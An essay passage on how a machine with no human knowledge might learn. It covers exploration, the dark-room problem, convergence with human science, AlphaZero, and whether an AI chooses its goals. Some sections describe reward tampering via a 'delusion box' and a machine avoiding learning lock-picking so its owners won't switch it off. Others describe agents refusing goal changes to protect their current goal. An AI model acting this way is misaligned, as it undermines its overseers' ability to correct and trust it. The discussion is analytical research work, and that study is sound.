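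One remedy for the dogmatic prior is a version of Thompson sampling that chooses among whole worlds instead of levers. The agent picks a possible world at random, weighted by its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. About once in every hundred picks, the machine in the side room would pick a world where leaving is safe. If leaving brought more reward in that world, the machine would walk out and discover whether leaving really was safe. Another agent, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, which shrinks over time. Finding out whether the door is dangerous would give the machine about 0.08 bits, so BayesExp would eventually try the door.

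Leike proved that Thompson sampling eventually does about as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up. If the door leads to zero reward forever, the agent will probably go through it at some point and learn this too late. It will still count as doing as well as possible, because nothing it could do afterwards would help. If the door is safe, a more cautious machine might never find out.

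### The dark room

The curious machines in the library sought information or surprise, but a machine built to avoid surprise might choose the side room because nothing happens there.

The idea that such a mind might decline to learn comes from a debate about the human brain. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things perceive, learn and act in ways that keep surprise low over the long run. Critics object that the best way to avoid surprise would be to find a dark, quiet room and stay there, which people and most animals don't do.

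Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Suppose an animal's model gives silent darkness a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each of eight outdoor scenes a probability of just under 1 in 8. The scenes keep changing, but each one surprises the animal by only about 3 bits, while the dark room surprises it by about 10, so the animal will leave. On Friston's account, animals that live in caves have evolved to expect those conditions.

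Thornton, the information theorist, worries that this answer is too flexible. If he goes to a football match and finds the players running round the edge of the pitch, he can stop being surprised by deciding that he is watching athletics. If an agent may use any interpretation, the claim that it minimises surprise becomes true by definition, and if it has none, it ought to head for the dark room. Friston replies that evolution and learning give the agent its interpretation.

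That reply may explain why people leave dark rooms, but it doesn't help much with a blank machine, which has no ancestors. Unless its builders give it a model that predicts a busy world, its expectations will come from whatever it senses first. After a quiet month in the side room, it will expect quiet and find the library surprising.

Defenders of the principle have another answer. Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent that minimises its errors over the long term will explore, because what it learns now will help it predict better later. This could lead the machine to enter the library if it expects to need it some day. But if it can stay in the side room for good, it will make hardly any errors there, and exploring won't improve on that.

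Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that hunger doesn't solve the problem either, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They liken the claim that we leave the room because we predict we will to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that explanations of this sort are either false or flexible enough to fit any behaviour.

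In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that we hold some predictions so firmly that they work as goals. If you firmly predict that you will be well fed, you reduce the error by eating instead of changing the prediction. In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a room with a drip and a thermostat that keep your body in perfect balance. They doubt that you would stay there either. To explain why you would leave, the theory has to add predictions about seeing friends and going for walks, which they say brings desires back under another name. They also give the example of someone who predicts that he will drink too much tonight and takes less cash so that he won't. A machine that acted only to make its predictions come true would not try to prevent something it predicted.

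I think Sun and Firestone have the stronger argument about human motives. An engineer doesn't need to settle the question. She can give the machine a firm prediction that it will be in the library, and it will go there because she built that prediction in. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes a similar choice for an artificial agent. Under the usual formula, the agent would stay in the part of its world where it expected the least surprise. Changing a scaling parameter makes it choose actions that it expects to improve its model.

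### Taking control of the reward

A machine that seeks surprise can also get stuck if it finds something more rewarding. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the term "dark room" to any state so rewarding that an agent tries to stay in it. Its example is a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes so it can keep washing them.

A more capable machine might take control of the reward signal itself, which AI safety researchers call reward tampering. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its sensory input with anything it likes. An agent that seeks reward would set the box to show the maximum reward. They argued that a knowledge-seeking agent would have no use for the box, because inputs it chose itself can't teach it anything about the world.

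Whether using the box is a mistake depends on what the agent wants. Faking the battery gauge's reading works perfectly if the machine in the side room wants the number the gauge sends it, but is useless and possibly dangerous if the machine wants a charged battery.

Even a machine that only wants the number may have to keep learning, because someone could switch it off or the building could burn down. Suppose it gets one unit of reward a day from the tampered signal, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that something will permanently stop the signal. It can expect about 1,000 more units. If a month of study would halve the risk, it could expect about 2,000, so the study is worth the time. It might learn about wiring, fires and the habits of the people who own the building. Ring and Orseau concluded that under reasonable conditions, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves like an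 agent whose only task is to survive.

This is a good objection to the idea that such a machine would stop learning altogether, but it doesn't suggest that the machine would study broadly. It would have no reason to read about beetles, for example, unless they were damaging its cables. It would also need to keep some of its senses outside the box to detect dangers such as fire. And if it cared only about tomorrow's reward, halving the risk would be worth 0.0005 units, so it might not study at all.

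### When knowing makes things worse

Even free information can leave an agent worse off if one of the other assumptions behind Good's theorem fails. London and Mohseni identify who discovered several of these failures. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, for example, showed in 1971 that information can do harm because of how others respond to it.

Suppose two machines each have a solar panel, and a storm is going to destroy one of the panels. The surviving panel will produce 20 units, and each machine needs 10 to keep running. If neither knows which panel will survive, they can agree to share, and both will keep running. If a free public forecast reveals which panel will survive before they agree, the machine with the working panel has no selfish reason to share, and the other machine shuts down. Both would therefore prefer that nobody made the forecast.

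A machine might also decline to learn something because of how people would respond to its knowing it. If its owners would switch it off for learning to pick locks, it has a good reason not to learn, even if the skill would be useful.

Good's theorem can also fail for agents that treat their own choices as evidence about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes ideal agents of this kind, which extend AIXI by predicting their own actions as well as their observations.

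A version of Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in decision theory, shows why such an agent might refuse to look at something. Suppose the machine's builders can predict its choices with 99% accuracy. They leave it a small battery holding 1 unit and a large sealed one. They have put 100 units in the large battery only if they predicted that the machine would leave the small one behind. A machine that treats its choice as evidence takes only the large battery, and expects 99 units. If it could check the large battery first, its choice would no longer be evidence of what was inside, so it would take both. The builders would probably have predicted this, so it would expect only about 2 units, and should therefore refuse to look. A machine that considered only what its choice would cause would take both batteries anyway, and would have no reason to avoid looking.

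An agent may also have trouble with evidence if it can't settle on exact probabilities, which seems quite likely for a beginner. London and Mohseni credit Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld with showing that Good's theorem can fail for such agents. Suppose someone offers the machine a favourable bet on a fair coin. A sealed card is marked heads or tails, and the machine has no idea which, so it considers every probability from 0% to 100% possible for the card being heads. If it learns whether the coin matches the card, then whatever the answer, it has to consider every probability possible for the coin too. A machine that judges bets by the worst case would then turn down the bet it would have accepted before, so if it could foresee this, it would rather not be told.

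Finally, an agent may expect to misuse what it learns. An investor who knows that she panics and sells after a bad day may do better if she doesn't check the price of her shares. A machine could have a similar reason to avoid a persuasive book, if it expected to believe the book whether or not the book was right.

People avoid information for many of these reasons. Most adults at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease with no cure, choose not to be tested for the gene that causes it. Someone might refuse because the result wouldn't change what she does, because she worries about how an insurer would respond, or because she doesn't trust herself to cope with the result.

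She might also dread knowing. Good's theorem leaves this reason out because it treats beliefs only as guides to action, not as pleasant or painful in themselves. A machine would have this reason only if its goals included something about its own beliefs. For example, a machine that wanted to feel sure of its theories might avoid an experiment that could refute its favourite.

### Telling the reasons apart

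To find out why the machine is sitting in the side room, you would have to change something and see how it responds, because watching it wouldn't be enough.

| Why it stays in the side room | What you could change | What it should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Studying costs too much | Make studying cost nothing | Study anything that might be useful |
| It thinks leaving would be a disaster | Make staying almost worthless | Leave, if it expects enough outside |
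| It avoids surprise | Make the lights and sounds in the room unpredictable | Look for somewhere more predictable |
| It controls its reward signal | Put the signal at risk | Study whatever threatens it |
| It worries about how others will react | Convince it that nobody will find out | Study in private |

These tests aren't perfect. A machine in a noisy room might leave because it dislikes the noise for some other reason, and a suspicious machine might not believe it is alone. The best approach would be to make one change at a time, undo it, and repeat the test.

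Declining to learn can also be an act of will, and the physicist David Deutsch thinks a general intelligence must be capable of it. Suppose a company offers to pay a chemist well to learn how to make nerve gas, which she could easily do. She refuses because she has decided that nobody should spread this knowledge, and she wouldn't change her mind even if the company doubled the offer or promised to keep the knowledge secret.

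But a machine might also keep refusing because its builders gave it a fixed aversion to chemistry. A better test is to change the facts behind the refusal. If the chemist learned that hospitals needed the knowledge to make an antidote, she might reconsider, while the machine's aversion would remain. Even this wouldn't prove that she had chosen her values, since a machine that calculated how to prevent deaths might change its mind for the same reason.

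Just asking the machine wouldn't settle the matter either. At first it would have no language to answer in. Once it had learned one, a machine with a dogmatic prior could sincerely say that going through the door would be a terrible mistake, and it might sound as thoughtful as the chemist.

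## Would it reach conclusions different from ours?

If a machine without human knowledge studied physics, its theories might turn out much like ours, or it might describe falling cups in a way that no human has thought of. It could also differ from us without disagreeing. If it studied beetles while we studied tides, it would know things that we don't, but none of its beliefs would have to contradict ours. It is harder to say whether it would answer the same question differently than we do.

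### Why shared evidence brings learners together

The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known result in favour of agreement in 1962. Their theorem concerns two learners who start with different priors, see the same growing body of evidence and update correctly. If their priors agree about what is possible, their predictions about everything still to come will almost certainly end up the same:

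$$\sup_A\big|P(A\mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)-Q(A\mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)\big|\to 0$$

*P* and *Q* are the two learners' probabilities, and the *x*s are the evidence so far. The expression on the left is the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event *A*.

Suppose a coin either is fair or comes up heads 80% of the time. A doubter starts out 99% sure that it is fair, and a believer starts out 99% sure that it is biased. The coin then comes up heads in four of every five tosses.

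| Tosses | Heads so far | Doubter's chance of heads next | Believer's chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.3% | 79.7% |
| 20 | 16 | 59.7% | 80.0% |
| 40 | 32 | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| 60 | 48 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Learners agree about what is possible only if they give zero probability to exactly the same things. Like the machine that learned nothing from 999,999 ones, a third machine that was completely certain the coin was fair would never come to agree with the other two, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If it were any less certain, it would agree eventually. A machine that gave the biased coin one chance in a million would need about 72 such tosses to reach even odds. The theorem sets no general limit on how long agreement takes, so two learners could disagree for longer than either of them exists.

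The doubter and the believer can also agree and be wrong. If a mechanism in the coin makes it land tails on every toss after the hundredth, both will confidently predict heads, because neither had considered such a coin.

A machine with AIXI's kind of prior is less likely to fail in this way, since it gives some weight to every computable world. Leike and Hutter report that if a forecaster who knew the true source of the data would make *E* errors, a learner that has such a prior and only watches is expected to make *E* plus a number that grows no faster than the square root of *E*. So there is good reason to expect that a machine that watched the sky for long enough would predict eclipses about as well as our astronomers do.

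### A learner that chooses its evidence

The machine in the thought experiment chooses what to study, so it may never see the evidence that would lead it to agree with another learner.

Suppose two identical machines can each run one experiment a day. Half of all physics experiments give a useful result. For chemistry, the machines think the rate is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, and it is really 70%. Each tries one chemistry experiment. The first machine's experiment fails, so it now thinks there is only a 30% chance that chemistry is the better subject. It gives the next chemistry experiment a 42% chance of success, which is below the 50% for physics, so it switches to physics permanently. The second machine's experiment succeeds, so it gives the next one a 58% chance of success. It continues with chemistry and, unless it soon has a run of failures, becomes almost certain that chemistry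 is worth studying.

The two machines had the same prior, lived in the same world and reasoned correctly, yet they may disagree forever. This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins, because the machines have seen different evidence. The unlucky machine would change its mind if it could see the lucky one's evidence. Human scientists can read each other's results, but a machine alone in the world can use only its own.

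These mistakes would also tend to make a solitary, selective learner too pessimistic about whatever it had given up. It would discover that it had overrated a subject by continuing to study it, but it would drop a subject it underrated and so miss the mistake.

The example assumes that the machines care only about the next day's result. More patient machines would try chemistry for longer, though a long enough run of bad luck could still make them give up. Whether two machines reach the same conclusions may also depend on what they want. AIXI can keep its initial bias forever, while knowledge-seeking agents eventually lose theirs. Given unlimited time, two knowledge-seekers in the same world would make the same predictions, but two electricity-seekers might not.

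A learner's body also limits the evidence it can gather. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. A machine that could hear but not see would similarly miss the stars, unless it guessed that it was missing something and built an instrument to detect it, as people did with radio telescopes.

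### When two theories predict the same thing

Even learners with identical evidence can explain it differently. At noon on midsummer's day, a vertical stick at Aswan in Egypt casts almost no shadow. At Alexandria, about 800 km to the north, the Sun's rays make an angle of about 7.2 degrees with a vertical stick. The Greek scholar Eratosthenes assumed that the Earth was round and the Sun very far away. On those assumptions, 800 km is a fiftieth of the Earth's circumference, because 7.2 degrees is a fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth is about 40,000 km around. But the same measurements also fit a flat Earth with a small Sun about 6,300 km above it. Ancient Chinese astronomers used shadows to calculate the Sun's height above a flat Earth.

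A third stick would show whether the Earth is round or flat. If you put it 5,000 km north of Aswan, the angle should be 45 degrees on a round Earth and about 38 on a flat one. A machine that made only the first two measurements could reasonably believe either theory.

Sometimes no observation can decide between two theories. Hendrik Lorentz explained the odd behaviour of light by supposing that objects shrink as they move through an invisible aether, and Einstein used the same equations in 1905 without the aether. Lorentz's theory in its final form predicts the same result as special relativity for every measurement, so more evidence would not bring their followers to agree, even under Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Physicists chose Einstein's version largely because it was simpler and led to further discoveries.

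A machine might share that preference for simplicity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a broad trend in physics from predicting patterns, to finding laws that summarise them, to finding principles from which the laws follow. On this account, a discovery matters because it compresses more phenomena into a simpler mathematical structure, whatever its discoverer had in mind. James Clerk Maxwell first reached his theory of electromagnetism by imagining tiny whirling vortices. Physicists later dropped the vortices and kept the equations. A blank machine could plausibly find equivalent equations through a different picture. But it might not write them in a form we would recognise, because what counts as simple depends on the language you start with.

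People have disagreed in this way too. According to eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Newtonian Worldview*, two communities accepted incompatible physics between about 1700 and 1740, because the theories of Descartes and Newton met the standards of the time for a good theory equally well. In Descartes's theory, matter filled space and swept the planets along, while in Newton's the planets attracted each other at a distance. The two camps also disagreed about the shape of the Earth, which could be measured. Newton's followers expected it to be flattened at the poles, and leading French astronomers thought it was elongated. In the 1730s an expedition to Lapland measured it and found that it was flattened.

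Standards for what counts as an explanation may also vary. Strevens, in *Knowledge Machine*, imagines philosophers from Atlantis who admire a visitor's technology but pity her for understanding so little, since her theories don't explain anything by their standards. He reports that many historians of science see the past as a chain of such islands, each with its own idea of an adequate explanation. A blank machine wouldn't have inherited any of these ideas. It could agree with us about where every planet will be next year and still think we hadn't explained why the planets move as they do.

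### What AlphaZero found in chess

AlphaZero is the best-studied case of a machine working out a human subject for itself, though newer chess programs have since overtaken it. In 2017 it started with only the rules of chess, played 44 million games against itself, and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether the network had learned concepts that human chess players use, such as material balance and king safety. They found that a simple formula could recover many of these concepts from the network's internal activity. During training, the values the network seemed to place on the pieces also moved towards those in beginners' books. Nobody had told AlphaZero that a queen is worth more than a rook, but any player who wants to win has good reason to learn this.

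AlphaZero reached its knowledge of chess openings by a different route from humans. In early records, human players nearly always opened by pushing the king's pawn two squares, and they tried other openings over the following centuries. AlphaZero began by treating all the first moves about equally and then narrowed its choices. Separate training runs could also settle on different replies to the Ruy Lopez, a centuries-old opening, so even copies of one program with the same rules and aim didn't always learn exactly the same chess.

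This method has the same weakness as Eddington's net, because it can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. AlphaZero had clearly learned other things. It would give up pieces for an advantage that appeared many moves later, and it often marched the pawn at the edge of the board towards the enemy king. Kahn (2026) reports in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that chess players often called its style "alien", though its strange moves often proved brilliant. He gives a similar example from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert commentators were sure that move 37 of the second game was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win.

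A machine could reach conclusions different from ours that we can still understand. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, the LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2025) observes that people can mostly follow AlphaZero's games, because a superhuman chess player is still playing chess. He is less sure about AlphaGo's move 37, but suggests that Go players may be able to understand it by rethinking parts of the game. He thinks how well we can understand a machine's reasoning depends on the subject.

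In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn chess concepts from AlphaZero. They searched the network for concepts that seemed to be missing from human games, and kept the ones they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero. Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again with new positions. All four did better the second time, although nobody had explained the concepts to them in words.

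With only four players, it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with unusual positions. The researchers had also thrown out any concept that the weaker network couldn't learn. Their experiment therefore suggests that some of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught, but it doesn't measure how much can't.

A bigger limitation is that AlphaZero and the grandmasters had the same goal, winning, and the rules of chess defined what counted as a win. In open inquiry, a learner has to choose the question and decide what would count as an answer. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, points out that an AGI playing chess could choose the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. If a blank machine did that, we would have no reason to expect its opening theory to look like ours.

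### Do separate networks form the same picture?

Outside games, the main evidence for convergence comes from networks that learn from different kinds of data. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks represent the world in more similar ways as they improve. They gave pictures to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared which items each network treated as similar. For example, the two agree if the vision network places a photograph of a harbour close to one of a lighthouse and the language model places their captions close together. More capable language models agreed with the vision networks more often.

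The agreement still reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 16% of an item's nearest neighbours in one network were also among its nearest neighbours in the other, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was mostly noise or a real difference.

Both kinds of network had also learned from data made by people, who chose what to photograph and write about and tend to choose harbours more often than patches of mud. The result fits the idea that learning about the same world leads different learners towards the same picture of it, but it would also fit the idea that these networks were copying human interests. A machine that had gathered its own data would be a much better test.

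### Escaping a mistaken consensus

David Silver thinks such a machine would have an advantage over one that learns from our writing. In an interview with *Wired*, he gave the example of a world where everyone believes the Earth is flat. A language model that learned from that world's writing would believe it too, while a learner that could test the world for itself might discover the truth. He and Sutton make the same point with their examples of outdated physics. They call an agent without this contact with the world "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", in a passage quoted in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025).

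The Vatican Observatory's *Galileo Condemned by AI* relays a similar argument. A language model trained on everything written up to Galileo's time would contradict him, because the writings of Aristotle, Ptolemy and their many followers would far outweigh those of the few authors who agreed with Copernicus.

Researchers have begun to build models that come close to this. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on no text published after 1930. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its training data was 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. Its answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

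That supports Silver's claim that a model which learns from text takes on the outlook of the people who wrote it. It isn't evidence that the model can't correct them, since a thoughtful person in 1930 might have made the same forecasts. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) proposes the harder test of giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and seeing whether it discovers special relativity. Talkie couldn't take this test because its training text includes books from the 1920s that explain the theory.

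Today's ordinary models can't take it either, and an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests how misleading their answers would be. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival accounts, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether, and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. Three of the five pairs came from history and two were invented. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the researchers disguised them. It still got relativity right every time, probably because the formula was recognizable. On quasicrystals, an unusual kind of solid, it dropped from 100% to 50%. The model seems to have remembered which theory was accepted instead of judging the theories.

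Silver's argument is strongest where the consensus is wrong and easy to test. In the flat-Earth world, a machine could test the belief by comparing the shadows of three sticks placed far apart. But most of what people believe about the physical world is correct. A machine that began without that knowledge would have to rediscover the boiling point of water, the circulation of the blood and a great many other facts before it had much chance of correcting us.

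Rediscovery in the real world is also slow. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million practice games had been a physical experiment lasting one minute, running them one after another would have taken almost 84 years. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) describes a panel with Silver on which the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer raised this problem. Cranmer said that learning by trial and error works well when experiments are fast and nearly free, but that even harmless experiments on real equipment take time and money. Other experiments are dangerous. Another physicist on the panel, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, described using a learning machine to steer the protons in the Large Hadron Collider, where a single mistake could melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that such machines should learn where the mistakes are small.

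Cranmer also doubted that particle physics was a good place to search from scratch for a replacement theory, since its present theories already predict some quantities to many decimal places. He thought the flow of the atmosphere would be more promising. If he is right, a blank machine's physics would be most likely to differ from ours in subjects we understand poorly.

### Where would a new explanation come from?

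All of this assumes that the machine can think of the right theory. Deutsch argues that updating probabilities can adjust existing guesses or choose among them, but can't produce a new one. If the flat Earth and the round Earth are the only shapes on a machine's list, measuring more shadows will never add an egg-shaped Earth. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch thinks that all new knowledge comes from inventing explanations and then criticising them.

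A direct reply to Deutsch's objection comes from models of an ideal learner that starts with every hypothesis a computer could simulate, and so doesn't need to invent any. Its hypotheses include the egg-shaped Earth and special relativity, the latter perhaps with a very low weight that evidence could raise. Deutsch's objection works against this learner only if some true theories can't be put into a program, or if a program that predicts perfectly can still fail to explain, as followers of Lorentz and Einstein might each say of the other's theory.

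Deutsch's objection is much stronger against any machine that someone could build. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, so no computer could try them all as programs. Leike and Hutter show that a computer can approximate Solomonoff's standard version of this kind of prediction by improving a preliminary answer for as long as it runs. The answer eventually gets close to the correct one, but nobody can tell when. A real machine therefore has to decide which programs to try first, and a good method for doing that would be a method for making good guesses. Deutsch hasn't shown that such a method can't be mechanical. AlphaZero, after all, came up with chess ideas that no human had given it, though it had only legal moves to choose from.

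Some discoveries need more than a good choice among familiar options. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that a theory can absorb small discrepancies by adding corrections, but that an unbounded contradiction requires new axioms. For example, nineteenth-century physics implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy, which no small correction could fix. Max Planck's formula avoids the infinity by treating energy as coming in packets. The paper also discusses Zahavy's *LLMs Can't Jump*, which argues that language models lack the bodily experience that gives physical words their meaning, and proposes that they learn in simulated worlds where they can act. A blank machine with sensors would have the opposite difficulty, because it would have plenty of experience but no existing theory, such as Newton's, to revise.

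At first, a new explanation and a mistake can look the same. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes discoveries as lying on a narrow frontier of conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it, and finds that this frontier doesn't fully separate a language model's discoveries from its hallucinations. AlphaGo's Move 37 looked like a blunder until later in the game. If the machine gave us a new explanation for why the planets move, we would have to find a measurement for which its theory and ours predict different results, and then make that measurement.

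Deutsch thinks we could at least follow the theory. Any general-purpose computer can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory, and he concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can. If he is right, we could learn the machine's conclusions even if they differed from ours, as the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas. But a proof that took a thousand years to read would not be much use without a machine to help.

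## Is choosing one's own goals part of general intelligence?

Deutsch is confident that we could follow an AGI's reasoning, but he doesn't think anyone could dictate what it reasons about. He holds that a general intelligence chooses its own goals, as the chemist did when she refused to learn how to make nerve gas. If he is right, the builders of a blank machine could give it an initial interest in electricity or beetles, but they couldn't make that interest last. Many people who write about advanced AI believe instead that a machine could outthink every human and still be interested only in electricity.

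### Deutsch's argument

The argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* has four steps.

1. Thinking creates explanations. The thinker guesses them, and then criticises the guesses.
2. Objectives are ideas like any others. A thinker invents them as it goes along, and keeps modifying and improving them.
3. A fixed objective closes off ideas. Since Turing's design of 1948, chess programs have improved by confining their attention ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate, so they can't have the idea of doing anything else.
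4. Every idea must be open to an AGI. It must therefore be able to refuse to play chess, lose interest halfway through a game, or invent another one.

Deutsch concludes that nobody will create an AGI by the usual method of setting a target and training a program to hit it. He also doubts that anyone could test a program for the ability to disobey. As an example, he imagines compulsory school lessons in disobedience with an end-of-term exam, where pupils would presumably get extra marks for not turning up.

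David Deutsch later discussed a different test, proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Suppose a future model called GPT-8 worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for decades, and could explain why it picked that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He said we know people are general intelligences from their stories, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than mechanically turning them into actions.

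A blank machine would be a better subject for Altman's test than GPT-8, because GPT-8 could have learned from physicists' memoirs how people explain their choice of problem. But a machine that passed would only show that an AGI can choose its own problems. To show that an AGI has to choose them, you would also need to know that a machine assigned the problem couldn't have found the theory.

### The case that any goal will do

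The opposing view goes back to Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reasoning can tell you what is true and how to get what you want, but can't by itself make you want anything. If you learn that the kitchen is on fire, you run because you don't want to burn. Hume thought a desire couldn't be true, false or contrary to reason because it doesn't describe the world, though it can depend on a false belief, as when you want to catch a train that no longer runs. He therefore accepted that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger has not made a mistake in reasoning.

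Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a related claim about machines. His orthogonality thesis holds that a machine with any level of intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal". By intelligence, he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom includes scientific curiosity among the values we can't assume such a machine would share.

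The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple machine might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also says the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a machine the goal you had in mind.

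The thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs move people to act without any desire. A very intelligent machine could still have a desire for electricity strong enough to outweigh such beliefs, or it might never form them.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that the agent needs twenty years to read each time it checks it. AIXI shows that the claim holds for ideal agents, because it will pursue any reward you give it.

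Armstrong's best argument about machines that someone could build uses an oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. If you connect an oracle to an ordinary machine whose goal is to get electricity, the ordinary machine can ask what each of its plans would lead to and pick the one that yields the most electricity. Together, they form a superintelligent machine that seeks electricity. Anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible therefore has to say that nobody could build the oracle.

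Deutsch could accept that conclusion. On his account, an oracle able to explain what nobody had explained before would be a thinker, and it could refuse to answer. Armstrong would then have built a captive scientist with an employer rather than a single mind with a fixed goal. Armstrong suggests a similar arrangement, in which one program contains a gunman and his victim, and the victim uses all its ability to serve the gunman's goal. He expects a victim with a humanlike mind to adopt the goal fairly soon, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors. Deutsch expects some such captives to rebel, as human slaves have done.

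This disagreement is partly about words, since Bostrom would call a machine intelligent if it planned well, while Deutsch reserves "thinking" for whatever creates new explanations. They could both be right about a machine that planned well but never created new explanations. But they would still disagree about whether a machine that wanted only electricity could discover relativity while trying to build a better power station.

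### Why a mind would keep the goal it has

Even if a machine could have any goal, it might not keep the one it has. The usual argument that it would keep its goal is that an agent uses its current goal to judge whether to change it.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Somebody suggests that it rebuild itself to pursue happiness. The AI correctly predicts that it would enjoy being happy and would never want to change back. It also predicts that it would spend resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes. If it expects to make 1,000 cubes as it is and 700 after the change, then

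$$\mathbb{E}(\text{cubes}\mid\text{keep the goal})=1{,}000\;>\;\mathbb{E}(\text{cubes}\mid\text{change it})=700$$

and it declines. Its future happiness doesn't appear in the calculation, because the AI doesn't yet care about happiness.

This may sound less obtuse if you imagine yourself in the machine's place. Suppose an alien offers you a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would beg not to be changed back, but you don't consider that a reason to take it.

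In exceptional cases, changing a goal is the best way to achieve it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and is captured by a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems. The captor can read its prisoner's code and orders it to adopt the captor's goal. If the prisoner refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the prisoner obeys, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The prisoner adopts the new goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

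Bostrom gives some less dramatic cases. An agent might come to value keeping promises for its own sake so that others could safely make deals with it. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if that part took up a lot of memory and was very unlikely to matter. And people who don't particularly like children sometimes decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake.

The argument works well for a finished mind that knows what it wants, can predict how a change would affect it, and can prevent the change. A blank machine can do none of these things at first. Learning could change its wants before it knew it had any to protect. Its wants might also conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that AIs can have messy goals, including goals about which goals to have, and give the example of a mind with 200 unrelated wants. If a machine wanted both to see every room in the building and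 never to be surprised, it would have a reason to give up or weaken one of those wants.

### Does a fixed goal close off ideas?

Chess programs are not enough to support Deutsch's third step. A chess program can't consider leaving the game because its programmers gave it only chess moves to consider, not because its goal is fixed. With the same goal and more options, it might consider bribing its opponent, finding a weaker one, or cutting off the electricity to the hall.

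A machine that wants only electricity could similarly think about poetry if someone offered it electricity for a poem. It could invent a new game to amuse the engineers at the power station. It could even consider whether electricity is worth wanting, though it probably wouldn't act on the answer. The third step is wrong to equate having an idea with acting on it.

A better version of the step starts from the fact that no mind has time to explore every idea. People studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to encrypt messages. A machine that wanted electricity would probably have spent those centuries on something that looked more useful, and missed the discovery. But a goal the machine had chosen for itself would also direct its attention while it held that goal, and a machine with the fixed goal of understanding everything could have studied primes from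 the start. This version therefore counts against narrow goals, whether or not they are fixed.

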